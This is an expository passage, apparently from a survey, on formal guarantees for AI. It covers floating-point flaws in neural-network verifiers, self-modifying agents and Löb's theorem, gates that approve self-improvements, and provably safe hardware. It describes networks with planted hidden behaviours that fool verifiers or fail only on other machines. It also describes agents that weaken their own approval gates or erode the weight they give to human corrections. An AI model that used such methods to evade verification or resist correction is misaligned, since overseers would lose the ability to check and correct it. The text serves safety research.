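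The 2026 competition introduced a richer specification language, which can express properties that relate several networks or several runs of the same one. Proving more properties will still take faster tools. The researcher who proposed one set of problems ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about networks trained to be easy to certify, and it failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

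### One sum with two answers

Most of these proofs assume that the network calculates with real numbers, but actual networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation.

The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, but the next number it can represent is 2⁵³ + 2. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 falls exactly halfway between them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2⁵³. The order of the operations therefore matters:

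```
(2^53 + 1) − 2^53  =  0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1  =  1
```

A neuron may add hundreds of numbers, and just ten numbers can be grouped for addition in 34,459,425 ways. The order depends on the chip, the software library and how the machine divides the work among its processors. The file format that most verifiers read doesn't specify the order. Cordeiro and colleagues also note that software may merge layers to save time, or switch between different algorithms for the same layer.

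Rounding can also break properties that seem obvious. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's output, never decreases as its input grows. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic.

Rounding can make a guarantee false in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier may produce a wrong result about the ideal network, which uses exact arithmetic. Or the result may be correct for the ideal network, but the deployed network may behave differently because it rounds.

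### When the verifier is wrong

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a fault in MIPVerify, a complete verifier from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). MIPVerify had handled a network with more than 100,000 units. It turns the verification problem into an optimisation problem and passes it to general-purpose software, which uses floating-point arithmetic.

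Zombori and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour in a network that reads handwritten digits, so that a small change to any image made the network give a different digit. The change was well within the distance the specification allowed, so the verifier should have reported all the test images as vulnerable. It reported 4.38% of them, the same as for the unmodified network. With exact arithmetic it would have detected the behaviour, so this was an ordinary soundness bug in the verifier, like those in Lean's kernel.

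Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to add random noise of about one part in a billion to the network's parameters before verifying it. The noise did not affect normal accuracy. About half the time it permanently disabled the hidden behaviour, and when the behaviour survived, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. They expected that other attacks would get around this defence.

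Verifiers still make mistakes of more ordinary kinds. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The worst tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, gave none and finished second. These counts may miss some errors, because a false claim of proof normally comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include some problems with known answers, and others with counterexamples that are hard to find.

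### When the ideal network is not the deployed one

Better verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Such a verifier is theoretically sound because its bounds hold for the ideal network. It is practically sound only if its bounds also hold for whatever the deployed network computes on the machine where it runs.

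Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved in 2025 that a verifier that is sound in theory may not be sound in practice. The sum above shows why. Even a verifier that rounds carefully can miss the result a machine gets by adding in a different order. Suppose the verifier evaluates the sum as (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1. No rounding occurs, so it reports the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers. But a machine that adds the 1 first gets 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had used that order too, it would have reported [0, 2], which contains both answers.

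None of ten configurations of existing verifiers passed every case when tested on networks with planted behaviour. These networks scored 98.11% in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. Someone could therefore test and verify such a network on one machine, find nothing wrong, and deploy it on another where it almost always fails.

In programming-language terms, the deployment environment is an unmodelled extension. The competition's 2026 rules address this by letting a counterexample refute another tool's proof only if one fixed version of a standard program, running on an ordinary processor, confirms it with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

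The problem also appears in normally trained networks with nothing planted in them, as Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They adjusted the brightness of images until MIPVerify could only just prove the networks robust on them, then searched for nearby images that real software labelled differently. They tried 64 images with five ways of running the network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from Winograd, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors than the others. Both MIPVerify and the networks were rounding, so these cases do not show which of the two was at fault.

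Murray separated the two faults by using a certifier (a verifier that only issues certificates of robustness) that had been formally proved correct. It calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. It still issued false certificates, but for normally trained networks, the ones he found were for distances of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice. At the usual distances, his search found no false certificate for any test image.

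The results were worse when he assumed that an adversary controls the parameters. He altered three networks to magnify their rounding errors, which lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The certifier did not detect the changes. His search then refuted 24 certificates for the digit network, 204 for one that recognises clothing and 370 for one that recognises everyday objects, or 7.9% of that last network's certificates. These are minimum figures, since the search could have missed some.

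The disagreement over Rust's issue 25860 was similar. Rounding is a minor worry for someone who trained the network and wants to know whether it is robust, but a serious one for a regulator or customer who receives a network from somebody with a reason to cheat. A guarantee about what an AI agent can never do is most valuable in the second case.

### What it costs to close the gap

One repair is to set the order of every operation so that the network computes the same function on every machine, which the verifier can then model. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural-network computations that run on other people's hardware, reports that libraries for reproducible arithmetic exist but are significantly slower and take significant engineering effort. The slowdown is hard to avoid because hardware gets much of its speed from reordering operations. The proof also applies only to that implementation,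 as Zombori and colleagues point out, and a software update could invalidate it.

Another fix is to use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, unless the total becomes too large for the format. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach. They note that verification is both sound and complete for binarised networks, an extreme version in which parameters have only two possible values. But coarser numbers can make a network less accurate, and fixed-point networks need different verifiers because mainstream verifiers are built for real numbers.

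Murray keeps floating-point arithmetic and allows for the error instead. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the winning label's score exceeds a rival's. Let L be a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. The ordinary check and Murray's version are:

> Ordinary check: m − L·ε > 0
>
> Murray's check: m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the input itself, and E₂ bounds it at every input within distance ε. Both bounds assume the worst case and hold for whichever of the millions of possible orders of addition a machine uses. The check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, but it also rejects some inputs that the ordinary check certifies. The table gives the share of test inputs that each method certified in 32-bit arithmetic.

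| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured the actual rounding errors, which allows tighter bounds.

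This method is a good answer to the theorem of Szász and his colleagues, but it covers only small networks with plain layers that multiply, add and apply a function that needs no rounding. That excludes transformers. The method also assumes that the machine follows the standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, replaces extremely small 32-bit results with zero, so Murray ran the networks with other software. He proved the theory in Rocq, but he did not prove the Python program that applies it, so that program belongs to the trusted base.

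Low precision is a harder obstacle because the error bounds grow with the number of inputs to a layer and become useless when that number multiplied by the format's rounding unit reaches 1. In the 16-bit format Murray tested, this happens at 2,048 inputs, and even his narrower networks received no certificates. Large language models have much wider layers and usually run in 16-bit or smaller formats, so worst-case bounds of this kind are unlikely to help with the models used in today's agents.

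### A programming-language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that better algorithms alone will not fix these problems, because many come from poor languages and interfaces. When they wrote, the standard specification format had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines in that format, so mistakes were hard to spot. The format for the networks themselves was also poorly specified, and its documentation explained convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence. The 2026 specification language has a formal grammar and a type system, which fix some of these problems.

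They also describe an "embedding gap" between the things people care about and a network's numerical inputs. If "no" is encoded as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier may, for speed, consider every value in between, including meaningless ones such as 0.97. More seriously, a property of the network is useful only if somebody also proves that it implies the property people want from the whole program. Vehicle, a specification language that some of them developed, translates a readable specification into queries for a verifier and passes the result to a proof assistant, which users can use to prove properties of the surrounding program.

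For faults in verifiers, Ladner and colleagues recommend that the verifier write out a proof for a small separate program to check, as in a proof assistant. The verifier Marabou already produces such proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have written another checker that uses exact arithmetic, which is slower. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs from every tool in the competition. Checking these proofs would catch false claims about the ideal network, but a proof about real-number arithmetic would still not apply to a machine that rounds.

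Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally close that gap too, with a single language for training networks, specifying them and proving things about them. Its types could describe how numbers behave. If a proof relied on the rule that a + (b + c) equals (a + b) + c, the type checker would prevent the program from running with floating-point numbers, which break the rule. They admit that this language would be very hard to build, and that developers would have to verify or replace every fast library the network uses. In the short term, they propose keeping existing tools but giving each component a formal statement of what it assumes and guarantees. Jia and Rinard similarly suggested in 2020 that sound verifiers should come with a statement of which implementations their results cover.

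## Can a guarantee survive when the agent rewrites itself?

The proofs in the earlier sections all rely on something that stays fixed. A Java program can load new classes while it runs, but it doesn't rewrite the JVM that checks them, and a verified neural network keeps the parameters it had during verification. A self-modifying agent can change its code, parameters, goals or learning procedure. It may even change the procedure that decides which changes to accept.

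### The approver has to survive too

A guarantee for such an agent needs a preservation theorem, much like the one in a type soundness proof:

> If an agent is safe and approves a change to itself, then the changed agent is safe.

If safe agents approve only safe successors, and the first agent in a chain of changes is safe, then all the later ones are safe too. But suppose "safe" only means that an agent never causes a forbidden outcome by its own actions. Agent A might approve a successor B that never causes such an outcome itself but approves every change anyone proposes. B is safe by this definition, yet its successor could do anything, so it is false that safe agents approve only safe successors.

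The repair is to strengthen the definition of a safe agent, so that it must never cause a forbidden outcome and must approve only successors that are safe in this same sense. The induction then works, but A's task becomes much harder, because before approving B, A has to establish how B's approval procedure will judge proposals that nobody has made yet.

Designers can avoid this by keeping the approval procedure out of the agent's reach and using it to check every change. They then need a proof about only one fixed program, as with a type checker. But the procedure never improves, and an agent with wide access to its own computer may be able to reach it anyway. Much of the theory therefore deals with the harder case, in which the agent may rewrite everything.

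### A machine that demands proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The agent starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. The searcher looks for code that would rewrite the agent, and for a proof that running this code now leads to higher utility than leaving the agent as it is. Utility is a number the designers define, such as the expected sum of future rewards. When the searcher finds both, the agent runs the code, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

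The proofs start from axioms stored in the machine, which describe its hardware, its rewards, its initial code, and whatever the designers know about the environment. One axiom, for example, specifies how a counter marking the current place in the program goes up by one at each step. The searcher can change a proof only through six instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect theorem. ML's types similarly stopped anyone from forging a theorem in Edinburgh LCF.

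A machine that leaves its code unchanged can keep searching for a better rewrite, so the proof has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. He adds that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and that in some artificial environments it could never prove a rewrite useful.

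The guarantee holds only if the axioms are correct. A flipped bit in memory could falsify the axiom about the counter, and the proofs would then no longer apply to the actual machine. A mistake in the utility function would be worse, because the machine would make only those rewrites that provably serve the wrong goal.

### Where the proof gets stuck

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a simpler agent of nearly the same design. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component, the suggester, that it does not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The proof is in some formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback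 if the proof is invalid.

Anyone who believes what T proves can see that this agent never expects to do worse than its fallback. Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, whose fallback is no worse. The agent needs a proof in T that the successor will do at least as well as that fallback, so it tries to repeat the argument:

1. The successor will take either its fallback or an action that comes with a valid proof in T.
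2. If it takes the fallback, there is nothing to show.
3. If it takes another action, then T proves that this action is at least as good as the fallback.
4. Therefore the action really is at least as good.

The agent can establish the first three steps by inspecting the successor's code. Step 4 assumes that whatever T proves is true, and the agent has to justify this assumption inside T.

### Löb's theorem

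The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory can't usefully do this. Let T be a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let Prov(φ) mean that φ has a proof in T.

> Löb's theorem: if T proves "Prov(φ) → φ", then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

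1. Suppose T proves Prov(φ) → φ.
2. Let T′ be T with the extra axiom that φ is false. Then T′ proves that φ has no proof in T.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. T′ can carry out this reasoning too, so T′ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent. This means that "φ is false" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

An agent that adds to T the general rule "whatever my successor proves in this theory is true" makes the theory inconsistent. The rule covers every statement, including 0 = 1, so T would prove Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything, so the agent could find a valid proof in favour of every possible change.

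A narrower rule that covers only comparisons between actions doesn't help either. Fallenstein and Soares note that T would then prove every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy. Without any such rule, T stays consistent, but step 4 fails and the agent can't approve even an obviously harmless successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. According to the post announcing their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they wanted agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve building more, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

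The obstacle affects only proofs that the agent hasn't seen. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. If the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine can't conclude from the report alone that the statement is true, but it can fetch the proof and check every line. A fixed approver checks the proof for each change this way, as Lean's kernel does for each theorem, so it never has to trust a proof it hasn't checked. People who rely on the approver still have to believe in its theory, but they don't have to prove the theory sound within itself.

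### The button that nobody presses

The trouble is more than a quirk of formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice again with the same source code.

The agent reasons that if it waits now, its next version will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. Since the button gets pressed either way, it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

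The agent makes its mistake by trusting its successors' reasoning too much. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't complete the argument, so it presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents the mistake, and any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Christiano and colleagues tried replacing proofs with probabilities, but Fallenstein and Soares report that almost the same paradox reappeared.

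### A theory that vouched for itself

Type theory has a famous case of misplaced trust in a system's own principles. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a theory with a type of all types, including itself, and gave a proof that every computation in the theory finishes. If the proof had been correct, False would have been unprovable in the theory, because a finished proof of False would need a form that the rules don't allow.

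Jean-Yves Girard then showed that False can be proved in a theory with a type of all types. The result, now known as Girard's paradox, also explains what was wrong with Martin-Löf's supporting proof. The flaw was in the proof's assumptions rather than in a careless step. They were as strong as the principles of the theory the proof was about, so they were inconsistent too.

By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, while an inconsistent one can because it can prove anything. So if an agent announces that it has proved its own theory sound from within that theory, that is a warning sign. A proof in a different, well-studied theory is much better evidence, though people still have to trust that theory.

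Lean and Rocq avoid Girard's paradox by arranging types in levels. Ordinary types belong to one level, that level belongs to the next, and no level belongs to itself. The simplest fix for self-modifying agents uses the same idea.

### Partial solutions and their costs

One repair, from the 2013 draft, uses a sequence of theories. T0 is ZFC, T1 is T0 plus the rule that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same rule about T1, and so on. No theory in this sequence asserts its own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't cause a problem. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, since T7 includes the rule that whatever T6 proves is true. But each rewrite uses up a level. After seven rewrites the agent has only ZFC left and can't justify another successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this repair and admit that it isn't very satisfactory.

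They find another construction more promising, an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each trusts the next, so the agent never runs out of theories. Each theory trusts the next only on statements of the form "for every time t, a certain checkable condition holds at t". One of their examples of such a condition is that up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world. A guarantee that something never happens has this form if a computer can check the condition at each time. "The button will get pressed eventually" does not have this form, so the lazy argument about the button does not work as it stands.

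This repair suits safety guarantees best, because it gives up trust mainly where they don't need it. Fallenstein and Soares also show that it covers comparisons of total future reward, provided later rewards count for less and every quantity is computable. But the agent still needs a computable model of its environment and a correct formal statement of the condition, and a real agent would have neither for a condition as vague as destroying the world.

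Weaver instead adds a new word to the theory, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, yet if the original theory is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. It avoids this by leaving out the rule that whatever is assertible is true and by restricting reasoning about assertibility. Designers would have to program the agent to act on assertible statements as though they were true, so the designers, rather than the agent, would take the step that the agent can't justify.

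Weaver also shows that one property Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hoped for is impossible. They wanted a theory that proves "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, A(n) is provable in this theory". Let A(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in the theory. The theory can prove that every A(n) is provable, because if n does not encode such a proof, checking n proves A(n), and if n does, the theory is inconsistent and can prove anything. With the desired property, the theory would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

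Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief designed to avoid the obstacle, and points out that several standard ones become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential statements. Limiting the agent's memory and computing time doesn't remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources, as Critch proves in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Critch also uses this version to show that programs can cooperate by proving things about each other.

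### Would the agent want to keep its goals?

Even an agent that can verify its successors might choose a successor with different goals. In 2016, Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter found that whether a perfectly rational agent would do so depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose a robot whose goal is clean floors could rewrite itself so that its only goal is to sit still. Whether it does depends on how it evaluates the change. If it scores the future by the goals it will have then, it makes the change, because the changed robot would be perfectly satisfied. If it ignores how the change would affect its own behaviour, it finds no difference between changing and not changing, and may change by accident. If it predicts that it will sit still and scores that future by its present goal, it expects dirty floors and refuses.

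Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify is harmless for the third kind of agent, which anticipates how a change will affect its behaviour and judges the results by its current utility function. They assume that the agent always picks the best available action and can evaluate the outcomes. The theorem holds for any goal, so an agent with a bad goal would keep it too.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek et al., 2020) drops the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational. It considers four flaws: the agent sometimes chooses a slightly worse action, its goals differ slightly from human values, its model of the world is slightly wrong, or it weighs the future against the present incorrectly. The harm from the first flaw can grow exponentially over time, but the harm from the other three does not grow.

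If an agent can modify itself, one small error today can destroy everything it cares about later. Suppose an agent counts each future step 10% less than the one before, and each choice loses at most 0.1% of the total value it expects. It could accept a change that makes it useless from step 66 onwards, because those steps make up less than 0.1% of the total as seen from today (0.9⁶⁶ is about 0.00095). An agent that couldn't modify itself would reach step 66 and again lose at most 0.1% of what lay ahead.

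This is a worst case, and an agent's errors may not include such harmful changes. But every trained system sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one available, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to any agent people could build today.

### Approval by testing

No one runs a practical agent that proves each rewrite useful. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), self-improving systems, even those named after Gödel, now rely on statistical tests of their changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own supporting code and depends on external benchmarks to tell whether a rewrite helped. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agent, which brings back the question of who approves the evaluators.

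Testing leaves some chance of accepting a bad change, and as with rare holes in a proof checker, the risk builds up over many attempts. If the chance is 0.1% for each change and the changes are independent, the chance of accepting at least one bad change in 1,000 is about 63%. A gate that gets stricter over time keeps the total risk lower. The table compares three policies, where n is the change's position in the sequence.

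| Chance of accepting a bad change at step n | At least one in 1,000 changes | At least one in 1,000,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% divided by n | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% divided by n² | 0.16% | 0.16% |

The chances in the last row add up to less than 0.17%, however long the agent runs. The total in the middle row has no limit, but it grows so slowly that this hardly matters in practice.

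The calculation assumes that one bad change doesn't affect the next decision. If the gate is part of the agent, a bad change can weaken the gate and make it more likely to accept bad changes in every later decision. A proposer that learns from rejections also violates the assumption, as with the AI systems that searched Lean's kernel for bugs.

A gate must also let good changes through, since a gate that rejects everything is perfectly safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk finite and still accept good changes forever. The gate in the main theorem is a classifier that sees a few measurements of each proposed change, and safe and unsafe changes overlap in those measurements. Let δ be the chance that it accepts an unsafe change and a the chance that it accepts a safe one. Then:

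> a ≤ C·δ^β

C and β are constants that depend on the overlap, and β is less than 1. Suppose β is 0.75 and the gate lowers δ in proportion to 1/n². Then a falls at least as fast as 1/n^1.5. Both sums stay finite, so on average the gate accepts only a limited number of good changes, even if the agent runs forever. The theorem covers any δ that shrinks like a power of n fast enough to have a finite sum. It doesn't cover some slower schedules, for which a classifier can in principle meet both requirements.

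Scrivens's calculation for a fixed number of changes is more useful, because it covers every schedule. Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the values of δ over a million changes add up to at most 1, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 of every million safe changes. A verifier that proves half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000. In three systems that Scrivens measured, the centres were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart, which by the same formula reduces the classifier's 87 to fewer than two.

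This argument has gaps too. Scrivens calls a system with finite total risk almost surely safe, but a finite total only gives it some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. The main theorem also assumes that the mix of proposals stays the same, whereas an improving agent would propose different changes over time. An extension allows the mix to vary within limits. A stricter gate also needs more labelled examples. If δ shrinks like 1/n², running the gate for ten times as many steps takes at least about ten thousand times as many examples.

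The verifier in the comparison applies the margin check from robustness certificates to changes in a system's parameters (its adjustable numbers) instead of its inputs. With a safety margin m and a limit L on how fast behaviour can change as the parameters change, every change smaller than m/L is safe. The theorem does not apply to the verifier because the verifier finds a region with no unsafe changes, and the overlap assumption rules out any such region for the classifier. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the verifier approved 35.2% of safe changes to 147,456 parameters. Scrivens had to estimate L for this test, so the result is not a proof. The version with proved bounds handled at most 17,408 parameters.

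### What no gate can do

A better verifier can't get every decision right. Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They construct a candidate program that runs the gate on that program's own code. The program answers a test task incorrectly if the gate would accept it and correctly otherwise, so the gate must either accept a bad change or reject a good one. They checked their main theorems in Lean.

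Letting the gate use randomness doesn't help, and hiding its code only makes the bad candidate harder to find. A gate that searches many proposals for one good change, instead of judging each one, has the same problem. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, but that alone is no reason to think humans would do better.

This theorem rules out a gate that accepts every good change and no bad ones, but a safety guarantee requires only that the gate accept no bad ones. A sound gate may reject good changes, just as a sound type checker rejects some safe programs. Moser and colleagues confirm that a gate can be sound if it accepts only changes with valid proofs. Such a gate misses infinitely many true improvements, but nobody knows how many of those would matter in practice.

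*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change. It then argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting safety certificate, and that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because a capable supervisor would need a supervisor too.

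The theorem follows from Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. But we can still prove such a property for a well-chosen system. Suppose an agent may rewrite itself freely, but all its actions pass through a small fixed program that blocks a certain command. A proof that the agent never issues the command remains valid however its behaviour changes, as long as it can't alter the fixed program. Gumbau Mezquita counts such shields as a loss of generality. If so, the conclusion is mostly about what counts as "general", and many people would gladly accept that loss.

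Time limits remove the self-referential trick, because a candidate can't run the whole gate within the time the gate gives it. Moser and colleagues show that a gate with a time limit and a finite list of proposals can find an improvement whenever the list contains one. They measure improvement with a score that counts only answers given in time, but the true score can still fall. The table shows their construction for six tasks.

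| Agent | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too late | Tasks failed | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After change 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After change 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After change 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate applies its own standard correctly, and nobody is trying to deceive it. Each change loses two slow successes and gains one fast one. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit. That would expose the loss, but an agent that learned the schedule could adapt to it, and they leave open how much harm that could do.

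### Staying able to learn

A self-modifying agent can also lose the ability to learn reliably from data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses the example of a learner that classifies numbers with a polynomial. With degree 1, it can place one boundary between two labels. With degree 99, it can fit any labels on 100 different numbers, even random ones, so a perfect fit to 100 examples is no evidence that it will label the next number correctly. If the agent keeps raising the degree because each increase improves its score, the score will eventually stop showing whether it has learned anything about new numbers.

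The VC dimension of a family of predictors is the size of the largest set that the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues take the union of all the families that an agent could reach by changing itself. They prove that reliable learning remains possible, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the VC dimension of this union is bounded. The agent in their setup makes a change only if it can prove an immediate gain in utility, so it can lose the ability to learn reliably even when every change is a proved gain.

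They warn that limiting the flexibility of each family of predictors does not limit the flexibility of their union. A family with one predictor has no flexibility, but an agent that can choose among infinitely many such families may be able to fit any data. The danger comes from combining the families, as it does when language features interact.

Wang and colleagues propose two gates that each change must pass. The change must improve results on separate validation data by a set margin and keep the agent inside a family whose capacity suits the amount of data. Under their assumptions, each accepted change improves the agent's expected results on new data.

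Real agents would struggle to meet those assumptions. The data must be independent draws from a source that never changes, but an agent that acts on the world changes what it sees next. The validation data must also stay independent of the agent's rewrites, but a system that tests hundreds of rewrites on one benchmark gradually tailors itself to that benchmark. Fresh test data would fix the second problem but would take resources to collect. The capacity limit is easy to state for polynomials but is less useful for large neural networks, which often learn well even though their capacity is too great for bounds of this kind. The theorem is also about prediction errors, so an agent could satisfy it while learning to do harmful things very accurately.

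A later paper by the same three researchers, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), argues that the property to preserve is "teachability", meaning that an agent can still learn from human correction after any permitted series of changes to itself. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and its changes to itself gradually reduce the weight it gives to the corrections. If each change cuts that weight by 10%, after 50 changes a correction has about 0.5% of its original effect. The agent may still pass every test of its current behaviour.

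They suggest giving the agent a batch of corrections from time to time and measuring whether its behaviour changes in general or only on those examples. They also suggest reserving part of the agent's capacity for future corrections and protecting it from ordinary optimisation. This would be an invariant stored inside the agent, so, as with agent B, the protection lasts only if the agent can't edit whatever enforces it. Their definition counts only changes that the agent's own control layer or an external lock permits, so the external lock is the safer choice. The work is a position paper with a small simulated study, and it doesn't prove that any such safeguard holds.

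Teachability also conflicts with the goal preservation that Everitt and colleagues proved. An agent that judges every change by its current goals has a reason to resist corrections to them. If those goals might be wrong, preserving teachability is the better aim, but then the agent can't be left to decide which corrections to accept.

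## Can a proof cover an agent's effects on the world?

A type checker can stop an agent's code from writing to a file, and a verifier can bound a small network's outputs. But most of the harm people fear from AI would happen outside the computer, such as in a patient's blood, a power grid or a DNA laboratory. Two proposals aim for guarantees that extend to the physical world.

### Hardware that asks for a proof

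*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that dangerous machines act only after checking a proof, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Type safety was one of the original applications. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to secure hardware that checks a formal rule before a drone flies, a chip runs an AI program or a laboratory machine makes a piece of DNA.

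Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. In the world they propose, the design software would reject any design that was not provably safe for humans, and the chips, the DNA machine and the drones would each require safety proofs too. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a checker like Lean's kernel would verify it.

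They expect most of the deployed software to be ordinary code with proofs, because neural networks look too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as this kind of code. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon be able to find the proofs, and it now writes Lean proofs millions of lines long. Deciding what to prove is still hard. Even a specification that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which they call "quite easy" to write formally, allows a thief to log in with a stolen password, and "safe for humans" is far harder to define.

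### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors. A guaranteed safe AI system needs three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. It should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of including too much.
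- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It may set a maximum probability of harm, which society should ideally choose through collective deliberation.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Type soundness theorems have the same structure, with evaluation rules in place of the world model. The big difference is that a world model must represent uncertainty. If designers know how likely each possibility is, the model can include the probabilities. Otherwise, it can list the possibilities, and the proof must hold for every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since an accurate and understandable model of a person may be impossible.

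They grade each component on its own scale. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
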